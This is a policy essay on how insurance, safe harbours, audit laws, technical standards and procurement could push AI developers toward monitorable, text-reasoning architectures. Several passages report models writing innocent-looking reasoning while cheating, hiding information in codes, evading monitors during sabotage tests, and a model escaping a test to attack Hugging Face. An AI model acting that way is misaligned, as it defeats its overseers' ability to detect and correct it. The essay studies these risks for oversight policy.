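An insurer can't spread its risk across half a dozen AI developers as it can across a million drivers, and the largest developers may decide to pay for accidents themselves. But with so few customers, the insurer can inspect each one closely. Half a dozen premiums might never cover a trillion-dollar accident, and Trout and colleagues expect the worst risks to need a dedicated mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds or government support.

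### What insurers do in 2026

Most insurers cover AI agents without having decided to. Older policies for cyber attacks, professional mistakes and general liability don't mention AI, so they may cover its mistakes even though nobody has priced the risk. Trout and colleagues call this *silent coverage*. Insurers have begun to respond by excluding AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. Such exclusions apply equally to readable and opaque models, so they give nobody a reason to prefer either.

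A smaller group sells policies specifically for AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from Armilla, a start-up that tests a chatbot first and pays for losses if the chatbot later performs worse than expected. AIUC tests agents against its own standard before covering them. Trout and colleagues describe this coverage as early and inconsistent.

They recommend that insurers ask about a system's safeguards and how well the customer's staff understand and govern AI, and that insurers require performance tests and attempts to break the system. The overview of their recommendations doesn't mention architecture or monitorability, but it includes advice to vary prices with a system's specifications, which could cover both. No insurer seems to have published a form with questions about how much a model can reason without writing anything down, or how often a monitor catches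 it misbehaving.

Insurers may not yet ask enough about simpler matters. In one survey cited in the report, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between them is only weak evidence.

### The records of cyber and nuclear insurance

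Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and for years it did little to improve security. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) studied policies filed with American regulators and found that many insurers charged a flat rate or set prices by a customer's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted prices for security practices. Insurers' questionnaires included little about customers' technical infrastructure.

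Silent coverage caused expensive disputes too. After the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, lost in two New Jersey courts, and settled in 2024.

When ransomware claims rose around 2020 and insurers started losing money, they raised prices sharply, and many refused to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to an employee's phone. This is good evidence that insurers can spread a precaution quickly. But multi-factor authentication is cheap, easy to check and possible to add to an existing system. A readable architecture has none of these advantages, and insurers might demand one only after catastrophic losses.

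Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent for insuring catastrophes. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must buy all the private liability insurance available, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes, up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that unless Congress decides otherwise.

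Each nuclear operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and grade plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures the operators' own property, considers the Institute's grades when setting premiums. AI developers could similarly inspect one another's designs through a common body, without publishing them.

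Insurers deserve only part of the credit for nuclear safety, because a government agency also licenses reactor designs and inspects plants. The limit on liability also weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. As the table shows, $16 billion of cover would give the developer in the worked example a discount of only $80 million. The nuclear record supports joint inspection more than reliance on premiums.

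Trout and colleagues also warn that insurers could stop covering AI developers after a large AI accident. Developers that kept operating without insurance would then no longer have an insurer checking on them. Insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and the loss of coverage froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

### Dean Ball's proposal

A *safe harbour* protects a company from some kinds of legal claim if it meets a stated standard. The best-known version for AI is by Dean Ball, who also writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests the following arrangement:

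1. Lawmakers authorise a government body to license private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer can choose a certifier, which checks every year that the developer is meeting those standards.
4. While it holds a certificate, nobody can bring a tort claim (a civil claim for harm, such as negligence) against it because a customer misused its models.
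5. The government body regularly reviews the certifiers and can take away their licences.

A developer that behaves recklessly or deceitfully would lose its protection. A developer whose model escaped during a test and attacked somebody would also lose it, because no customer had misused the model. The proposal would therefore not have protected OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

Ball wants to certify companies instead of individual models, because companies change their models constantly. This approach would work well for monitorability, since a certifier could look at a developer's research practices and at the models it uses only internally, which are the first to have new architectures. The certifier could also pass safety findings between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing them directly.

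Protection from lawsuits over misuse would influence design only if certifiers required readable reasoning and the protection was worth more to the developer than the monitorability tax. We can use the worked example to test a broader safe harbour that also covers accidents. The table assumes strict liability and a developer that can pay at most $20 billion. Its figures add the yearly cost of the readable design to expected payments to victims.

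| Who gets protection from accident claims | Cost of opaque design | Cost of readable design | Design the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $300m | $400m | Opaque |
| Any certified developer, whatever its design | $0 | $200m | Opaque |
| Only certified developers with a readable design | $300m | $200m | Readable |

A safe harbour can get developers to build readable models where liability alone fails, but only if the certificate requires the readable design. Even then, victims of accidents involving these models would get nothing from the developer, and the developer would have no financial reason to take precautions beyond those the certifier required. A certificate that ignored design would have the same disadvantages, and developers would keep the opaque model.

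This loss of deterrence is a serious objection to any safe harbour. Ball limits the loss by having his safe harbour cover only misuse, and he would consider ending the protection for very large harms, for instance above $500 million in property damage. He also suggests that, above that level, courts could instead presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise.

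Critics also worry that certifiers would compete to be lenient, since developers could choose among them. Credit-rating agencies, which earned their fees from the companies whose securities they rated, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's main safeguard is that when a certifier loses its licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses protection. This would give developers some reason to avoid careless certifiers. But a government might hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would suddenly expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits.

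Standards can also fall behind the technology. A certifier that banned latent reasoning in 2025 might have missed heavily looped models in 2026. Ball argues that competing private bodies would adapt faster than a government agency. He may be right, but whether they would adapt in the right direction depends on what they stand to lose. Some supporters of private certification would require each certifier to deposit money that it would forfeit after failures, much as an insurer loses money on a bad risk.

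### What the laws kept

California came close to adopting a version of this bargain. An early draft of SB 813, available in the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model before the injury. As a California State Assembly committee described it, a later draft had no such presumption in its standards for auditors but would have created a state commission to write "advanced safety standards". Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more limited law on 9 September 2026.

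The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set rules by January 2028 for approving independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audit might help a developer persuade a jury that it was careful, but the law gives the developer no immunity or presumption in its favour.

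An organisation applying for approval as an IVO proposes its own tests and methods, so it could choose to measure monitorability. But it couldn't force a developer to improve the result, and a developer that disliked the test could hire another IVO or none. Developers may pay IVOs at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Independence can be expensive even for a nonprofit. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free.

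Newsom signed AB 1405 along with it. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors can't have financial ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from working for that company for a year after the audit. The digest mentions no legal protection for a developer that passes, and no requirement to examine architecture or monitorability. AB 1405 could make audits more trustworthy, but it doesn't reward developers for a readable design.

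The federal FRONTIER Act would go further by making verification compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before a House committee in September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to hire a licensed IVO if, over three years, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would get access to unredacted records, examine both internal and released models, and report at least every six months. A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day.

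The bill protects the IVO but gives the developer no safe harbour. People could sue the IVO over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan explains that the bill would block new state rules on auditing frontier developers but preserve laws that apply to everyone. Ordinary negligence claims against developers should therefore survive.

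An IVO could assess monitorability, because applicants for a licence propose their own measures and the bill requires them to assess how developers monitor risks. If the government accepted those measures, the IVO could report low monitorability as a weakness and recommend a different architecture. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises this flexibility because Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards into law. Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, also supports the bill.

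However, the recommendation might not change the design. The bill fines a developer for failing to respond to an IVO's report, but doesn't directly fine it for rejecting the advice. The regulator could require corrective action in some circumstances. The government could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a gradual loss of monitorability would rarely qualify as one.

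The bill's definition of acceptable risk is also too loose to favour readable designs. Under it, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking precautions into account. If the model in the worked example brings benefits of several billion dollars a year, even the opaque design passes, because its expected accident losses are only $750 million. Unless regulations set a stricter requirement, an IVO could insist on readability only by showing that the opaque model's risks exceeded all its benefits.

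IVOs would still have a selfish reason to report a loss of monitorability. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. It might therefore warn about an opaque architecture against its client's wishes. The developer would have to publish the warning but could redact trade secrets.

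## Technical standards and disclosure rules

Under California's SB 813 or the federal FRONTIER Act, an independent verifier could report that a model had become hard to monitor. But neither text specifies how to measure monitorability or how low it may fall. A technical standard could specify both in three ways.

A *design rule* prescribes how to build a system. It could cap a model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of steps it can take without passing through readable text. A *performance rule* prescribes a result, such as a minimum score on tests of monitorability, and lets the developer decide how to reach it. A *disclosure rule* only requires the developer to report its model's depth and score.

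| Rule | What an inspector needs | Likely way round it | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on depth | The architecture, training plan and settings in use | Hidden reasoning that the count misses, for example between agents | Any performance that greater depth would have added |
| Minimum score | The model, its original reasoning and an agreed set of tests | Training the reasoning to look right in tests | Longer reasoning, or a finished model that it can't release |
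| Report both | Enough access to check the published figures | Flattering tests and settings | Staff time and some loss of secrecy |

### Counting hidden steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat a model as a circuit of gates. Each gate adds, multiplies or compares two numbers, or applies a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. They illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

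1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. This takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights simultaneously (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
3. The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but doesn't apply the function, which takes 3 steps.

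The depth is therefore 9. In a language model that reasons in text, the count restarts at every token, so only the longest stretch between tokens matters.

Many circuits can do the same calculation, and finding the shallowest is usually impractical. The researchers therefore build one circuit and count its depth, which gives an upper limit on the minimum depth. They also restrict the circuit's size, because otherwise an enormous table of precomputed answers could replace any model and make it look shallow. Their software automates the count.

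Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research let each gate perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers. A single gate can then multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and apply the function, so the same model needs fewer steps. Fabien Roger, who proposed the limit of 100,000 steps discussed in the dispute over Astra, counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications. He counts four in each layer of an ordinary transformer.

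The choice of method makes a large difference. The table applies all three to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers.

| Counting method | Steps in one pass | Passes allowed by a limit of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Roger | 104 | 961 |
| Redwood Research | 1,954 | 51 |
| Google DeepMind | 4,490 | 22 |

If a law capped depth at 100,000 steps without specifying how to measure it, developers could choose the method in the first row. Redwood suggests reporting depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, which avoids most of this problem. By Google's count, the largest Gemma 3 model is 2.6 times as deep as the smallest, and Redwood's approximate formula gives about 2.7.

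A standard would also have to define readable text. Sheffield and colleagues set three main conditions for a point in the computation to count as readable:

- Training on material that people can understand, such as text or code, must first have taught the model what to output at that point.
- The developer must not have expanded the possible outputs, for example by adding invented symbols or rows of numbers.
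- The developer must not have changed the model so that it treats those outputs as another kind of data.

An inspector can check these conditions before training starts by examining the architecture, the training plan and the intended settings. The main advantage of a cap is that a developer can find out whether a design is allowed before spending heavily on it. The drawback is that the model will still count as shallow even if reinforcement learning later turns the text into gibberish.

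### How low a cap would have to be

Roger's limit, which would let a developer loop GPT-3 about 250 times, comes from *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. He devised the limit to settle a forecasting question about whether future AI would think mainly in text, so it is poorly suited to be a safety limit. If Geoffrey Irving is right that only a very low limit would help, a regulator needs to know what models can already do without writing out intermediate steps.

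The broadest measurements come from Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, who worked with colleagues at Redwood Research and other groups. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from reasoning in text before they answered. For each question, they estimated how long a person would need. Some times came from existing data or small trials with people, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. They then fitted a curve of this form to each model's results:

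$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks, and $h$ is the model's *no-CoT time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to plan a long-term bid for power. They expected a horizon of about 25 minutes by 2030, which they say would allow much more subversion.

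These figures may understate what models can do, because answering without written reasoning is an unusual task for a model trained to reason, and a model might also hide reasoning in innocent-looking text. They may also overstate it, because some of the questions test memory as much as reasoning. The UK AISI's result of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra came from competition mathematics alone, so it doesn't show that the forecast was four years too slow. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.6 minutes on the same test, and at the rate Ward and colleagues measured, the increase from Sol to Astra would have taken about three years.

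The same research produced an uncertain estimate that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles a model's horizon. The estimate comes from experiments with open-weight models, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* warns that several confounders affected those experiments.

Model size is one likely confounder. Redwood Research found that the depth of open-weight models has grown roughly with the fourth root of their active parameters, the number used for each token. On that pattern, a model 1.3 times as deep has nearly three times as many active parameters, so the extra parameters may explain some of the longer horizon.

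If the 1.3 figure were right, it would support Irving. A model ten times as deep as GPT-5.5 would have a horizon about 440 times as long, or roughly 22 hours. To keep the horizon below 25 minutes, a regulator could allow only about 2.2 times as many layers as GPT-5.5 has. Extra loops probably add less than extra layers, and the relationship is not reliable for an increase as large as tenfold. But a limit of 250 loops would be far too high even if each loop added much less than these estimates imply.

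A low cap on depth would eventually restrict ordinary models too. Redwood estimates that depth would grow about 22% a year if developers kept scaling up standard transformers. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps. Starting from that level, ordinary growth would reach a cap of 34,000 steps in about three and a half years.

The exact cap matters much less for models that reason at length without text. A model that ran 1,000 latent passes would exceed a cap of 34,000 steps unless each pass took fewer than 35 steps, and even Gemma 3 1B takes nearly 2,000 steps per pass. A fairly loose cap could therefore stop sustained latent reasoning without affecting current transformers. Setting a cap is harder for looped models, because some are as shallow as ordinary models and others are many times deeper.

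### How developers could get round a cap

A developer could release a model with two loops and raise the number later, so the rule would have to specify whether it covers the depth in use or the greatest depth at which the model still works well. Redwood considers the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure, but it also wants to know how far the developer could easily increase it. A regulator worried about Greenblatt's "dial" would need both figures.

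A developer could also disguise hidden reasoning as text by training one model to turn internal numbers into long passages of words and another to turn the words back into numbers. Each pass would begin and end with words, but Redwood's third condition excludes this design because the model uses the words as a code rather than as language. An inspector would have to understand the training method to notice, since the architecture alone could look harmless.

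A developer could also train a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one, which might teach it ways of hiding information that it wouldn't have found itself. Redwood therefore wants companies to disclose this kind of training. Agents that share their internal memories could get around the cap too, so Redwood suggests also tracking the total computation that a group of models can do together without passing through readable text.

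The count can also penalise a harmless design. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, repeats a small normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each procedure adds about 100 steps, or 12,200 in total, but handles only 16 numbers at a time and contains nothing the model has learned. Redwood says the procedure clearly couldn't carry any dangerous reasoning and calls the result a flaw in the definition. Redwood finds Kimi-K3, which is also unusually deep for its number of layers, somewhat concerning, though probably less so than an ordinary model that reached the same depth by adding layers.

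A regulator could make exceptions, but each one requires judgement, and the attraction of a cap is that it's supposed to need very little.

### A minimum monitorability score

A performance rule would require that overseers be able to monitor the model, which is what the public needs. Unlike a cap, it would catch a shallow model whose reasoning had turned into gibberish.

The tools for such a rule are improving. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's tests and the code for calculating its score. Outsiders can now run many of the same tests if the developer gives them the model's original reasoning. But a developer can train on published questions, so a regulator would need to keep some questions secret.

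The rule would have to specify much more than a number, because scores depend on which model does the monitoring, how much it sees, and how long the reasoning is. In the UK AISI simulation described earlier, the monitor missed *more* violations when it also read the full reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning only 0.3% of the time in chains of thought 10,000 characters long. OpenAI later reported 60.9% for Astra, but in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Models have less control over longer reasoning, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

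An average score can hide the most important failure. Suppose a law required an average of 0.75 on OpenAI's scale, where random guessing scores 0.25. A model that scored 0.90 on four tests and 0.30 on a sabotage test would average 0.78 and pass, although a monitor could hardly tell when it was sabotaging something. The law would need to set a minimum score for each kind of misbehaviour.

A more serious problem is that a minimum score rewards developers for training the reasoning itself. Baker and colleagues found that a model trained this way can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while it continues to cheat. This could happen without the developer intending it, since engineers might adjust the training until the model passed without knowing whether they had made its reasoning more honest or only more reassuring. Redwood considered requiring legible reasoning in its depth measure but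 tentatively rejected the idea, partly for this reason.

Inspectors could make cheating harder by trying to defeat the monitor themselves. The appendix to Redwood Research's September 2026 reporting proposal suggests giving a model an ordinary task together with a secret, harmful one, and checking whether it can complete the harmful task without a monitor noticing. Testers would first simply instruct the model to avoid being caught, then improve the instruction, and then train the model to evade monitors, because a model that is only instructed might deliberately do badly. These tests would reveal more than a standard questionnaire, but they cost more and depend on the testers' skill. Two competent teams might reach different results, which is a problem if a company can lose the right to sell its model.

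A performance rule also takes effect late in development. Tests on smaller versions can provide a warning, but a developer can't know the final score until it has trained the full model. By then it has paid for the training, and its staff and investors will be pressing for a release. Crash tests also come late, but a car maker can strengthen a door more easily than an AI developer can replace an architecture.

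### What Redwood wants companies to report

A disclosure rule wouldn't force a regulator to choose the right cap or score. Redwood's proposal asks for three things:

1. Companies would regularly report how much latent reasoning and latent communication their architectures allow, with outside evaluators checking the figures.
2. They would publish their evidence on how monitorability varies between architectures and training methods. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, apart from trade secrets.
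3. They would publish a policy that explains which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would convince them that such an architecture was still monitorable, and how they weigh monitorability against performance.

Companies would let evaluators interview staff. They would also publish how they calculate depth, so that nobody could make a secret design look shallow by using a more favourable counting method.

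Redwood's proposal includes internal prototypes because bad designs are cheaper to abandon early and because researchers need rejected designs for comparison. If a company tests five architectures and releases only the most readable, researchers can't tell from its public models how much monitorability the other four would have lost. The proposal excludes specialised image generators, which may be deep but don't reason about much besides images.

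Redwood acknowledges that companies would have to share some intellectual property. A depth multiple reveals little, but rivals could learn which research directions look promising from evidence comparing several architectures. This may be the biggest drawback of disclosure, and it would most hurt the company with the best ideas.

### What companies report now

The most detailed audit of current practice is *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Its first version appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, and an update covers disclosures up to mid-October. The researchers scored 21 possible disclosures on matters such as how informative they were and whether outsiders could verify them. The update recommends five:

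| Disclosure | What it would tell outsiders |
|---|---|
| Access to the original reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, for approved third parties | Whether the model still needs to reason in text |
| Naturalness, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Whether a person can follow the text |
| Faithfulness, from several kinds of test | Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor |
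| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning |

Checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful takes several tests because the reasoning can mislead in different ways. It may justify an answer the model had already reached, so researchers plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions using it. The text may also help the model calculate without expressing the calculation, so they alter the text and see whether the answer gets worse. To look for a hidden code, they reword the text while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording probably carried information.

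Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four items. The audit argues that reporting all five is feasible because at least one company has reported every item, but that is true only if partial reports count. A partial report may cover only one kind of task or appear in a research paper instead of a system card. Even for uplift, the companies use different tests, so readers can't rank them.

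Architecture is the most sensitive item. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share architectural information with outside evaluators when it is "highly relevant" to a risk assessment, but warns of leaks. Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators original reasoning in some cases. Both companies would still decide for themselves whether to share.

The Frontier Model Forum brief also recommends publishing monitorability results, but only where appropriate and once standard tests exist. The audit found no standard tests. Each company can therefore follow the recommendation without publishing results until the industry agrees on some. A regulator could end the wait by choosing a set of tests, even an imperfect one, and updating it regularly.

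The audit lets companies choose their own tests so that they can use the best available methods and have no single benchmark to train for. But they can also choose tests on which they do well. A compromise would be to require one common test and let companies add others.

Disclosure has already had some effect. OpenAI's report on Astra drew wide criticism, and US Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Sam Altman about the model. But OpenAI released it anyway, and the audit concludes that reputational pressure may not be enough. Google DeepMind has likewise called its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, although it says the model's reasoning remains legible and informative.

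Voluntary reporting can also put honest companies at a disadvantage, because a company that tests thoroughly and publishes a decline may look worse than one that never checked. Legally requiring every frontier developer to report would remove that disadvantage.

### What the law requires

No frontier AI law in Europe, California or New York caps opaque serial depth or sets a minimum monitorability score. European rules come closest to requiring disclosure.

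| Law | Whom it covers | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models presumed to carry this risk, mainly those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
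| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Before selling a model that carries systemic risk in the EU, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a *Model Report*. The report must describe the model's architecture in general terms, and should include information that helps the AI Office understand changes in risk. The Code's examples include new architectures that make models markedly more capable or efficient, and a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read.

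Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to report monitorability voluntarily. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the Code, this report becomes a filing to the AI Office. The Code also calls for signatories to give independent evaluators access to a model's chain of thought, if it has one, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Its list of possible safeguards includes methods for making written reasoning more transparent.

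The Code doesn't require a developer to keep its model's reasoning legible. A company can report that its new model is much harder to monitor and still comply, as long as it shows it has reduced the overall risk to an acceptable level. The Model Report is also confidential, although signatories may have to publish a summary, so customers and competitors can't react to most of what it contains. And because a company files the report only for models it puts on the EU market, it may not cover an opaque prototype that stays inside the company.

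Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer that gives it misleading information. If an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict or withdraw a model. In principle, it could use these powers against a dangerously opaque design, but it does not seem to have done so in any public decision.

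California's law addresses monitorability only indirectly. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally evades oversight. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring outside a test, and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it as a critical safety incident. This reporting duty is less effective when the developer can't read its model's reasoning, because it is less likely to discover the deception.

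SB 53 can also give a voluntary promise legal force. Large developers must follow their published frameworks and must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If OpenAI put a maximum depth or a minimum monitorability score in its framework, the state could fine it for ignoring the limit. However, the law doesn't require such limits, so a company can avoid this risk by keeping its promises vague.

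New York's lawmakers revised the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, though developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like California's law, the act doesn't require a readable architecture.

The fines differ far more than the duties. In the worked example, the developer needed another $175 million a year to choose the readable design. A $1 million fine would make almost no difference, even if it were certain. A European fine for a developer with a turnover of $30 billion could reach $900 million, so a 20% chance of the maximum fine would be enough, but only if the fine applied to building the opaque model. At present the developer mainly risks a fine for hiding the problem or managing the risk badly, which it can avoid by disclosing the problem and adding other safeguards.

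### Could a rule freeze today's architecture?

Rules that prescribe a design can outlast the reasons for them. From 1940, American cars had to use sealed-beam headlamps of standard shapes, which were a clear improvement at the time. European manufacturers later developed better lamps with replaceable bulbs, but US regulators didn't allow these on new cars until 1983. A cap on model depth could do similar harm if someone invented a deep architecture that people could inspect more reliably than written reasoning, because the law would forbid it.

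The objection applies mainly to a permanent cap. A performance rule would allow the new architecture if overseers could monitor it, and a disclosure rule wouldn't block anything. The Frontier Model Forum's preference for written reasoning would no longer apply once other methods gave as much insight.

According to the audit, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have suggested that developers who move away from the chain of thought should have to demonstrate that they haven't made the model harder to monitor. A legal cap could include an exception on the same principle, allowing a developer to build a deeper model if it supplied this evidence. This seems better than either a fixed cap or a minimum score for every model, because most developers would need only a simple check of their architecture, and the difficult tests would apply only to the few that exceeded the cap.

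The exception could still be too easy or too hard to get. If the tests were weak, a developer could train its model to pass them. If the regulator demanded proof that a model could never hide anything, no architecture would qualify, including the current one. It would be fairer to compare the model with the best readable model of similar ability, and to have the same people test both in the same way.

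DiffusionGemma shows how difficult that decision could be. Its developers argue that researchers can often work out what its intermediate numbers mean, but Redwood doubts that the methods for doing this will work as well on larger models. Under a cap that allowed exceptions, Google could use its evidence to get approval for the current model but would have to test again before building a much larger one.

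## Government procurement and subsidies

A government can encourage developers to build readable models without requiring it by law. It can make readability a condition of its own contracts or offer tax incentives for it. Developers can refuse either offer, and they will unless the money is worth more than the cost of complying.

### How large a customer has to be

The developer in the worked example needs another $175 million a year in profit before it will choose the readable design. If its profit margin is 20%, the government would have to buy an extra $875 million from it each year. With a 50% margin, $350 million would be enough. Threatening to withdraw existing purchases of the same size should work about as well.

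But the developer might build a readable model only for the government and keep selling the opaque one to everyone else. The table uses a 20% margin and invented costs for that separate version.

| Yearly government sales that depend on readability | Yearly cost of a separate version | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| $200m | $100m | Gives up the sales |
| $1bn | $100m | Builds a separate version |
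| $1bn | $300m | Makes its main model readable |

In the second row, government sales bring $200 million in profit. The developer keeps $100 million of this if it builds a separate version, but only $25 million if it changes its main model. It therefore builds the separate version, so the government gets the model it asked for while other customers still get the opaque one.

A developer can easily change a filter or a usage policy for one customer, but changing the architecture requires training another model, which is very expensive at the frontier. A requirement about architecture is therefore more likely than most to change the developer's main product, provided the government spends enough. The developer could instead offer an older, weaker model that happens to be readable, and officials would have to decide whether to accept it.

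The government must also be able to check that it got what it paid for. A contract could cite a model's depth or monitorability score, though both measures have weaknesses. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) go further and suggest that, for high-stakes decisions, suppliers should have to trace an output to the internal circuits that produced it. They concede that such methods take a lot of computing and expert labour and don't yet scale to frontier models. If a contract required this today, nobody could bid unless officials waived the requirement.

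Total government spending at each frontier developer does not seem to have been published, but some individual contracts are known. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Even if the Pentagon had spent all of it in one year, Anthropic would have made $40 million at a 20% margin, less than a quarter of what the developer in the example needs.

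But a government may have more influence than the profit on its current contracts suggests. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. They presumably expected larger sales later, or wanted the prestige and political goodwill. A developer with such hopes might accept a costly requirement for less than $875 million in sales.

### The Orange Book

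The US government once tried to use its purchasing power to get computers whose security outsiders could verify from their design. In 1983 the Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. A centre at the National Security Agency evaluated commercial products against the criteria and assigned each to a class. The counts below come from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

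| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users control who can open their files, and C2 systems also record what users do | 33 |
| B1 | The system labels secret information and stops programs from leaking it to people without clearance | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | The system also has a structure that evaluators can analyse thoroughly | 11 |
| A1 | The supplier also uses formal proof to show that the design follows a security policy | 4 |

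Officials expected suppliers to start at C2 and move up as demand grew, but by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, worked on an A1 system for most of the 1980s and cancelled it in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. Lipner was the manager responsible for that decision, so he isn't a neutral witness, but other suppliers had similar experiences. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 units of the first A1 system. IBM built a B2 system and then gave it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

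Agencies asked for high security but often relaxed the requirement when they bought systems. Evaluation could take years, so a certified system was expensive and out of date by the time it reached the market. The strict rules on secret information also made systems awkward to use, and in a Navy experiment with email, the system was almost unusable. Businesses didn't want these controls, so suppliers couldn't spread the cost over other customers.

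The government had more success with a less demanding requirement. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Suppliers responded by submitting their standard operating systems for evaluation, and it became hard for an agency to buy one that hadn't passed. C2 was close to what suppliers already sold, so they had little reason to make a separate government version. Lipner considers it an open question whether suppliers would have added the C2 features anyway.

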